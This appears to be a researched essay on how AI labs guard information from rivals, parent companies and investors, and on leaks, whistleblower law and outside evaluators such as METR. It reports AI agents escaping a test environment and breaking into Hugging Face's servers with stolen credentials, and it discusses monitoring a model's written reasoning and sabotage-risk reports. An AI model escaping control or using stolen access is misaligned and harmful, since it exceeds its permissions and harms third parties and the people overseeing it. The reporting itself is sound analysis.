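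Cleaner evidence comes from Michigan, whose legislature accidentally repealed its ban on noncompetes in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors there with those in states that still didn't enforce noncompetes, and found that job moves fell by about 8% in Michigan. The drop was larger among inventors with narrow specialities, which many AI researchers also have.

The effect on innovation is harder to measure than the effect on job changes. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied every change in how strictly states enforced noncompete agreements between 1991 and 2014. They found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement led to 16–19% fewer patents over the next ten years, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They also tested whether companies whose staff can leave freely might patent ideas they would otherwise have kept secret,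 which would increase patents without increasing invention. They concluded that the loss of innovation was real.

Some evidence also supports the employers' side. Jessica Jeffers found that established companies invested more in equipment when noncompetes became easier to enforce, but fewer people in knowledge-intensive industries founded new companies. Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman argue that Gilson's comparison exaggerates the role of noncompetes, because Route 128 depended on minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers. They add that Californian companies could keep people and ideas in other ways, such as deferred pay and lawsuits.

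Secrecy inside the company is another of those means. Suppose that 50 people at a lab know a method, a tenth of them leave each year, and two in five leavers join a competitor. Two people a year then take the method to a rival, even if nobody copies a file. To reduce that to one person every five years, the lab would have to limit the method to five people. A ban on noncompetes may therefore give labs a stronger reason to divide information among their staff. Researchers who know less have less to pass on when they move, which would take away some of the benefit Gilson described.

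The British experience suggests that labs still want secrecy even when they can use noncompetes. DeepMind can make some of its London researchers wait up to a year before joining a rival, but it still introduced its six-month embargo on papers.

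## Keeping information from a parent company or main investor

Unlike a rival that hires a lab's researcher, a parent company seldom needs anyone to take secrets out of the lab. It usually owns the email accounts, servers and intellectual property, and it can write the lab's employment contracts. Its executives can often ask for what they want to see.

Making the lab a separate company gives it only limited protection from its parent. DeepMind is an English company, and English law normally gives an employer the rights to what its staff write and invent at work, so DeepMind can legally own its research. But Alphabet owns all of DeepMind, and under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority, whatever the director's contract says. Alphabet could therefore replace directors who refused to share information.

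A main investor starts with much less access than a parent company and gets only what it negotiates. Google's stake in Anthropic, for example, came without voting rights, a board seat or the right to send a board observer, according to court documents that The New York Times obtained in 2025.

To keep something from its owner, a lab needs a contract the owner has signed or a structure that removes some decisions from the owner's control, or else it must simply not tell the owner. DeepMind's leaders reportedly tried all three between 2014 and 2021.

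### The agreement behind DeepMind's sale

Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, gives the most detailed early account of them. Before the sale in January 2014, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drafted by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if the lab ever created it, under the control of an Ethics Board, so Google could not take over that technology on its own.

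This account of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. A second source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. Hassabis declined to be interviewed, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, though it said ethics oversight had been a priority from the start. The contract has never become public. It is unclear whether the Ethics Board was the same body as the safety board that met at SpaceX in 2015.

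Hodson's source thought the agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing", but there are two reasons to doubt that. The agreement covered AGI, which did not exist, so it may not have protected the algorithms and half-finished systems DeepMind was building. It also concerned control of the technology, so Google could have learned how a system worked while still leaving the board to decide what to do with it.

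The agreement would also have been hard to enforce, because Google owned DeepMind after the sale. If Google had broken it, DeepMind's directors would have had to sue the shareholder that could dismiss them. Since 1999, English law has allowed outsiders to enforce a contract that gives them that right. The barristers could therefore have named someone to enforce this one, but nobody has said whether they did.

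In 2018 Google tested a different set of promises, about patient data from British hospitals. DeepMind Health, run by co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, handled the data. Suleyman had written in 2016 that it would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and he had set up an independent panel to review the division's work. One member, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mainly for show, according to several people familiar with the event. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it, saying members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

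In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that Google would absorb DeepMind Health. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. The review panel had no rights of its own and could not prevent the move. The hospitals, which were outside the Alphabet group and did have rights, had some power over it because DeepMind said their contracts would transfer to Google only with their consent.

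### Project Mario

When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone company, as Google's self-driving car unit soon did. Senior executives, including the finance chief, Ruth Porat, opposed the move. They considered AI too strategic to let go, and DeepMind had no customer except Google. Talks about a looser relationship continued for years under the code name Project Mario. In 2017, at a retreat in Scotland, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to break away, according to three people familiar with the event.

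Much of the detail comes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to tianpan.co (2026), a website that summarises the book. He had far better access than Hodson, but much of his material came from a leading party to the dispute. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds most of the book carefully researched and lists a few small errors. It also notes that Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

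DeepMind's leaders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google and three independents. If DeepMind and Google disagreed, Google would have needed two of the three independents to win. Suppose each independent sides with Google with probability *q*, regardless of how the others vote. Google then wins a contested vote with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is 22% if *q* is 0.3, 50% if *q* is 0.5 and 78% if *q* is 0.7. Small differences in the independents' sympathies would have changed Google's chances considerably, so the right to appoint them mattered more than the equal split of seats. Under the proposal, the directors could vote only on matters that DeepMind brought to them.

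DeepMind had a team that tried to apply AI to financial trading without Google's approval. People familiar with the work say it followed talks with the investment company BlackRock in December 2015 and grew to involve more than 20 researchers and engineers. A profitable trading business would have given DeepMind income that did not depend on Google. The system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but the project faded away.

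A lab can start work without its parent's approval more easily than it can fund that work alone. Hassabis promised a $1 million prize for the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo program and the Go champion Lee Sedol without first getting Google's agreement, according to a person familiar with the finances. Google's finance staff then had to rush to send the money.

The founders also sought money from outside investors in case Google refused to let them go. DeepMind's losses had grown about 30% a year, from £282 million in 2017 to £477 million in 2019. At that rate, the next three years' losses would have totalled roughly £2.5 billion, and the founders would also have had to replace the income that DeepMind earned from other Alphabet companies. Even with enough funding, they could not have taken the existing code and models without Google's consent. They would have had to start again with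 whichever colleagues followed them.

Still, the threat to leave had some force, because many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson also describes DeepMind's publicity as a source of leverage, since each celebrated result made the lab more valuable to Google's reputation. Alphabet had leverage too, as it reportedly delayed by two years when the founders could leave with their full payment from the sale.

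Suleyman allegedly told staff to contact him only through channels that Google did not run. This claim has weaker support than the talks do. No written instruction from him is publicly known, and Hodson's article does not mention the allegation. Such an instruction would have made sense during the negotiations, but there is no public evidence that Google searched DeepMind's email.

Google called off the talks about DeepMind's autonomy in April 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported this a month later, citing people familiar with the matter, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had proposed, among other ideas, giving the lab the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent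 on DeepMind, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). A council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's future work.

DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy". It did not deny the talks. The three main accounts rely on different sources and agree that DeepMind wanted more independence than Google would give it. The long negotiations suggest that the 2014 agreement was weaker than Hodson's source believed, since a lab with firm legal control of its most important technology would have had less need to ask for it again.

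### Google Brain and the end of separation

Little public evidence shows how much of DeepMind's code Google could read. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement reportedly dealt with control of future technology, and neither company has published its rules on access to files. DeepMind trained models on Google's chips, and in April 2016 it announced that it would move its research to TensorFlow, software for building neural networks that came from Google's own AI research group, Google Brain. File permissions could have kept Google's researchers out of DeepMind's folders, but some of Google's engineers would still have needed access to the machines that stored them.

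DeepMind and Google Brain were rivals as well as sister organisations. When they began working together on the Gemini model in early 2023, The Information reported in a headline that they had paused their "grudges". They had been training large language models separately, and sometimes on different principles. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and recommended about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each of a model's weights. A week later Google's researchers announced PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and had trained on 780 billion tokens, fewer than 1.5 for each weight. By DeepMind's rule, Google would have made better use of the same computing power by training a model about a quarter of the size on much more text.

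The timing shows that keeping two teams separate can be expensive for an owner that pays for both. It does not prove that DeepMind hid its result from colleagues, because Google must have planned such a large training run months earlier.

Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023. The announcement, Google DeepMind (2023), told staff that the changes would speed up progress in AI. The former rivals then had to work on the same models, and a barrier between them would have got in the way. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis became chairman in August 2026 and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over the lab, answering to Google's chief executive. Hassabis, who had once tried to take DeepMind out of Alphabet, also became Alphabet's chief scientist.

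DeepMind staff have since complained about Google's control of the places where they talk. In February 2026 Alex Turner, then a research scientist there, urged the company in a staff-only Google DeepMind discussion channel to support Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. Turner believed that Google disapproved of organising directly in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about a petition (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). About 250 people signed it.

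Google's administrators can access a channel even if it is closed to the rest of Google's staff. A manager could have used the list of hearts that helped Turner find supporters to see who objected to the company's plans. Turner had also told people not to share the petition outside the company, but it took only one recipient to leak it, and The New York Times reported on it.

By July, employees seeking union recognition in London had accused Google of shutting down or reconfiguring internal chat venues and stopping staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. In their letter, which was read out at a meeting with management, they also alleged that human resources had then reprimanded people who got round the restrictions (Khalili, 2026, *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start*). DeepMind replied that it offered employees "a variety of other channels".

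The letter comes from one side of a labour dispute, and outsiders can't check whether or how the chat venues changed. It contains no claim that Google read private messages. If the letter's claims are true, the parent company could exert control by closing the forum, which is simpler than surveillance.

### What Microsoft may use at OpenAI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is secret, but both companies published a summary of new terms in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The terms put a time limit on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's "research", which covers confidential methods and models meant only for research or internal use. "Research" does not cover model weights or architecture, which Microsoft has separate rights to.

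| OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's rights, October 2025 | Summary of April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, with safety guardrails | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Model weights and architecture, code for running and fine-tuning models, data-centre technology | Kept, outside the limit on research | Not listed separately |
| Confidential methods and models for internal use or research only | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
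| Consumer hardware | None | Not mentioned |

The most surprising item is the rights to internal models, because OpenAI had agreed that a company that also sells AI could have rights to its best unreleased model. The October terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which Microsoft described as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

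Microsoft uses its rights to OpenAI's IP. On a 2026 earnings call, it told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and reduce costs. On the same call, it promoted models it had developed itself.

An earlier clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended much of Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said that it would license only "pre-AGI technologies". A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the roughly $100 billion in profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached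 AGI.

Willison concludes that the clause ended in April 2026, when the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". That conclusion is reasonable for the payments, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft can still ask for confidential methods.

### Disputes over access

A right to use technology also does not necessarily include a right to an explanation of how it works. Microsoft encountered this problem with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had restricted internally by tenting. In autumn 2024, Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI unit, held a video call with OpenAI staff, including Mira Murati. The Information reported in March 2025 that he was angry because OpenAI had not provided documentation on how it made the model reason before answering. He told the staff that OpenAI was not keeping its side of the deal.

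Microsoft could already offer o1 to its own customers, but it also wanted the method, which would have helped it build a competing model. Outsiders haven't seen the contract, so they can't tell whether OpenAI had to supply the documents. But the dispute shows how a lab can deliver the model it clearly promised an investor and still resist by being slow to explain it. Suleyman had seen this kind of conflict from the lab's side when he was at DeepMind.

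In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, which made AI coding tools. Microsoft sells a competing tool, GitHub Copilot, and its agreement with OpenAI would have given it access to Windsurf's technology as well as OpenAI's own. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have Windsurf's technology. The purchase collapsed in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and several colleagues in a deal worth $2.4 billion.

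Microsoft's rights were probably not the only reason the deal collapsed, but they made the target company worth less to OpenAI than to a buyer without such an investor. The terms announced that October excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights. This protected the hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought from the designer Jony Ive a few months earlier.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board kept its plan to dismiss Sam Altman secret from Microsoft, reportedly until about a minute before the public announcement. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so the directors did not need its consent, and an earlier warning might have reached Altman. The board dismissed him on a Friday, and by Monday Microsoft had offered him a job and was ready to hire his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to join him there, and he returned as chief executive within days.

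Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview that week that customers had no reason to worry even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to the technology. "We are below them, above them, around them," he said. OpenAI's board had kept Microsoft out of its decision, but Microsoft could affect the outcome without advance notice. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

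OpenAI's other partnerships have also caused friction. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm. The April terms then allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider. Spreading its business among several providers makes OpenAI less dependent on one investor's machines.

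### How well the remedies hold up

Most of the available protections work well against a curious employee of the parent company and poorly against its chief executive.

| Remedy | What it can withstand | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | Quiet searches by the parent's administrators | A direct order to the lab's managers |
| Information wall | Sharing with a competing team inside the parent | Executives who manage both sides |
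| Contract carve-out | Demands for something the contract clearly excludes | Vague wording, or an owner that controls both signatories |
| Independent directors | Pressure on the lab's managers | An owner that can replace the directors or withhold money |
| Going off-system | Searches of company accounts and devices | A participant who talks, or a court order |

**Separate systems** need separate administrators. If the lab rents its computers from the parent but keeps the encryption keys, the parent can't secretly read stored files. It can still order the lab's managers to decrypt them, but then they know what it wants and can object. Forcing the parent to ask openly may be the most that a technical measure can achieve for a wholly owned lab. Separation is a serious disadvantage if the lab also has to give up the parent's computing power, since access to that power was one of DeepMind's main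 reasons for selling.

An **information wall** lets some of the parent's staff see the lab's secrets and bars others. For example, Microsoft could let its cloud engineers handle OpenAI's weights while keeping them from the team that builds its own models. Companies negotiating a merger often use a similar arrangement to protect sensitive prices. The wall is easy to maintain between two teams but hard to maintain among the executives who oversee both, because an executive who reads both teams' plans can't forget one lab's results when setting the other's budget.

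A contract carve-out works best when it names something concrete, as the exclusion of consumer hardware does. A carve-out for "core AGI technology" is much harder to apply because the two sides can disagree about what qualifies. Someone must also be able to enforce the contract. OpenAI can sue Microsoft, which is a minority shareholder, but a wholly owned lab would need an outside party with its own rights, such as the hospitals in 2018.

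Independent directors protect a lab only while they keep their seats. OpenAI's nonprofit could appoint directors without asking Microsoft, but DeepMind's proposed board would have depended on rules that Google, as sole shareholder, had agreed to and might later change. Giving an outside trust a special share with a veto over changes to the board would offer stronger protection. Google would have had to agree to that too, and its rejection of the nonprofit plan suggests it would have refused.

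**Going off-system** is the only remedy that needs no cooperation from the parent company, which probably explains its appeal. It works for a negotiating position that three people can discuss in person or on their own phones, but not for code or weights. An employee who moves company business to a private account may also be breaking company rules. If the parent finds out, it has a reason to dismiss that employee and will trust the lab's other staff less.

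### The parent's case for access

Owners and investors have good reasons to object when labs withhold information from them. Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses for years, and in 2019 the group wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of its $13 billion funding commitment to OpenAI, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's accounts for the 2026 financial year. Companies that spend that much will want to know whether the research is working. Microsoft's case is a little weaker than Alphabet's because it already gets something for its money, having taken in $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI.

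A parent company or main investor can also be sued over how a lab trains its models. In December 2023, The New York Times sued both OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles to train AI. A company that may have to answer for a lab's data collection has a fair claim to know how the lab does it. If the lab reveals a problem only after a lawsuit arrives, the company can no longer act to prevent the suit.

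Safety is the strongest argument for giving a parent company access to a lab's technical information. A parent that sees only the lab's own summaries depends on the lab to report its worst results, and the lab's managers may want to avoid a delay or an argument. The parent can pay for more tests, postpone a launch or shut a project down, but only if it knows there is a reason to. DeepMind's founders feared that one company would control a dangerous technology. If they had kept Google out, an even smaller group would have controlled it, with fewer people able to stop that group.

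A parent company or investor with access to a lab's models does not necessarily supervise them carefully, however. In late 2022, Microsoft tested its Bing search engine with an early version of GPT-4 on people in India, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it.

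A lab can let its parent supervise safety without handing over every method. The parent's reviewers could test the model, read the full results of the lab's own tests and hear promptly about serious incidents. They would rarely need the training recipe, and the parent could keep them apart from anyone who builds a competing model. This arrangement would not satisfy an investor that wants the recipe for its own products, and the 2025 terms gave Microsoft a right to the recipe.

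## Handling leaks, whistleblowers and outside evaluators

A parent company can usually insist on seeing a lab's safety results. Employees who think a regulator, an outside tester or the public should see them can't insist on it, and some pass the information on anyway. When the lab finds out, it has to decide whether it is dealing with theft, a careless remark, a leak to the press, a legally protected report of danger, or a conversation with an outside expert that revealed too much. It might call the FBI about a theft, but punishing someone for a protected report would be illegal.

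### One disclosure, several descriptions

One way to notice that a model is planning something harmful is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Suppose a lab invents a design that makes its next model cheaper to run but its reasoning harder to read. The design is an algorithmic secret that a rival would want, but it is also a safety problem, and an employee can hardly explain the problem to an outsider without revealing something about the design.

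| Who hears about the design | The lab's likely description | The employee's likely description | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that is recruiting the employee | Theft | An honest answer about past work | Copied files, or details that only the lab knew |
| A friend at a party | Carelessness | Small talk | How much the friend could learn from it |
| A journalist | A press leak | A warning to the public | Whether the employee had tried other routes |
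| California's attorney general | A breach of confidentiality | A protected report | Whether the employee had good reason to believe there was a serious danger |
| A tester the lab has hired | Unauthorised sharing | Part of the job | The tester's contract and the employee's instructions |

The employee's motive does not reliably indicate how much damage a disclosure will do. A journalist may publish the design, which would hurt the lab commercially even if the employee only wanted to warn people. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement will probably keep it from rivals, even if the employee had no permission to share it. One email can also contain both an authorised disclosure and an unauthorised one, if the employee answers a tester's authorised question and then adds a paragraph about an unrelated project.

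On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it had raised. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, who deny being the source.

### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. To investigate, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

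Two of the three people OpenAI dismissed had worked on that investigation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was the technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni, another researcher, was also trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three of violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) relays that account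 and notes that the timing was awkward because OpenAI had just promised to let outside groups test its models sooner.

On 9 October OpenAI wrote that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

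**The staff's account.** The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They argue in it that they acted within the working norms of the time. They say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company wrote its internal policies as the work went on. They also say Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

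Wang's explanation concerns leftover email access rather than outside testers. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages stayed mixed in with her own, and she says she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive one by accident.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

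OpenAI has not published what information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons, including the privacy of former employees and the risk of revealing the secret again. It told Forlini about a number of violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The main evidence that contact with an outside tester led to the dismissals is therefore Korbak's recollection of a conversation and Bloomberg's unnamed source.

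Korbak and colleagues write that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". This denial is narrow, because someone can share a detail they should have left out while still doing their job. The staff also mention a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which they consider mistaken and say OpenAI never raised with them. If that is the further breach OpenAI had in mind, it dismissed them without hearing their answer to it.

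OpenAI announced the three dismissals together, but the conduct behind them may have differed. The word "accessing" in its first statement fits Wang's story about the email account better than Korbak's dealings with METR. Wang's explanation does not support the early reports that all three had shared information with a tester.

It would also help to know what confidentiality terms covered the investigation. METR (2026) disclosed that its June evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was done under a standard non-disclosure agreement. If a similar agreement applied to the Hugging Face work, anything Korbak passed on went to people with a legal duty to keep it secret. He might still have broken a company rule, but that would probably have harmed OpenAI far less than a leak to a competitor.

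The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI signed up METR as one of its outside assessors in November. They also feared that former colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check because an employee who decides not to send an email leaves no evidence.

### The 2024 dismissals and exit agreements

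OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, as The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the "superalignment" team, which studied how to keep future, very capable AI doing what people want, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning. At the time it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. The Decoder mentioned the recent leak of Q*, a secret OpenAI project on reasoning, but had no evidence that either man was responsible.

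Aschenbrenner gave his version that June on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said he had written a document about safety and security measures for advanced AI, removed what he considered sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what had been confidential in it, OpenAI reportedly pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said that OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about weak security, and that it told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

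The case resembles Balesni's because both men say they removed sensitive details before sharing safety work. Korbak can argue more strongly that he was doing his job, because OpenAI had brought METR in, while Aschenbrenner apparently chose his own readers. In both years the public heard a company's general accusation and the employees' detailed defence, but never saw the documents.

A month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement itself. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than all their other savings. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published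 company documents that contained similar terms and had his signature.

OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, though he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. Soon after OpenAI dropped the terms, he spoke publicly about Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India.

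A non-disparagement clause does little to protect secrets, because a confidentiality agreement already covers them. The clause adds a ban on sharing critical opinions and unflattering facts that are no use to a competitor. In July 2024 whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

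### What whistleblower law protects

| Law | Who can rely on it | What they may report, and to whom | What it leaves to confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the lab | Smaller dangers, and anything told to journalists or outside testers |
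| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, 2016) | Any individual | A trade secret, in confidence, to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law | Dangers that break no law, and disclosures to the press |
| SEC whistleblower rules (US) | Anyone with information | Possible breaches of securities law, to the SEC | Safety problems that don't involve misleading investors |
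| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, introduced in 2025) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law, and serious dangers to public safety, health or national security, to authorities, Congress or the employer | Disclosures to the press |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to AI by the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law, to the employer or authorities, and sometimes to the public | Dangers that break no EU rule |

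Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act also counts only certain causes, such as a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Someone worried that models' reasoning is getting harder to read would have to show how this could lead to such an outcome. They might manage that for a particular model that can already break into other companies' servers, but would struggle to do so for a general trend.

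Protection also depends on who receives the report. METR is neither a public authority nor part of a lab, so an employee who told METR about a dangerous design couldn't rely on this part of SB 53. It also doesn't cover contractors, and it may not cover engineers who have no responsibility for safety. An older California law lets any employee report lawbreaking to an agency or a manager, but it doesn't stop employers from acting against staff who breach trade-secret confidentiality.

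In court, employees who do qualify need to show only that their report contributed to their dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That will be difficult if the lab gave its reasons only verbally. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter.

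The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity only if they suspect a breach of law, and much risky AI development is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs not to punish people who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

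The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would fill much of the gap by protecting staff who report serious dangers as well as illegal acts. As drafted, it would stop employers from using contracts to make staff waive these rights. Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company listed its shares, because existing federal law shields employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could include a false statement to investors about security.

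The EU's rules are broader. An employee may reveal a trade secret if they reasonably believe it is necessary to expose a breach, and no contract can remove that right. They may also go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules, and its main provisions began to apply in August 2026. Since the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, ignoring such a risk may be a breach. But protection from dismissal depends on member states' national laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco probably can't count on it.

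Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 applies to DeepMind's staff in London. It covers reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken a law, and voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report. It allows disclosure to the press only under strict conditions.

### Letting evaluators in

Labs can reduce the need for unauthorised disclosures by giving outsiders official access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that independent assessments help to confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. To do this, assessors must see information the lab would rather keep private.

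METR's access has grown since 2025. For a pilot review that year, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider exercise on the risks of AI agents used inside the labs. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

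In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

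Bank examiners have legal powers behind them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid a quarrel. The terms of access therefore affect how much an outside reader can trust the result:

- A right of approval lets the lab stop a report altogether. METR stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.
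- Redaction removes particular passages, and readers can allow for it if the evaluator marks the gaps.
- A delay protects a product launch, but if a lab releases a new model every six months, a report held back for three may describe a model that is about to be replaced.
- A narrow scope is the hardest limit for outsiders to notice, because an evaluator can't report that something is missing if it never knew the thing existed.

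An evaluator that has seen the full text can at least tell readers whether the missing parts matter. For METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. METR said that its report on the exercise with four companies left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) compared the public version with the original and judged, among other things, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were good.

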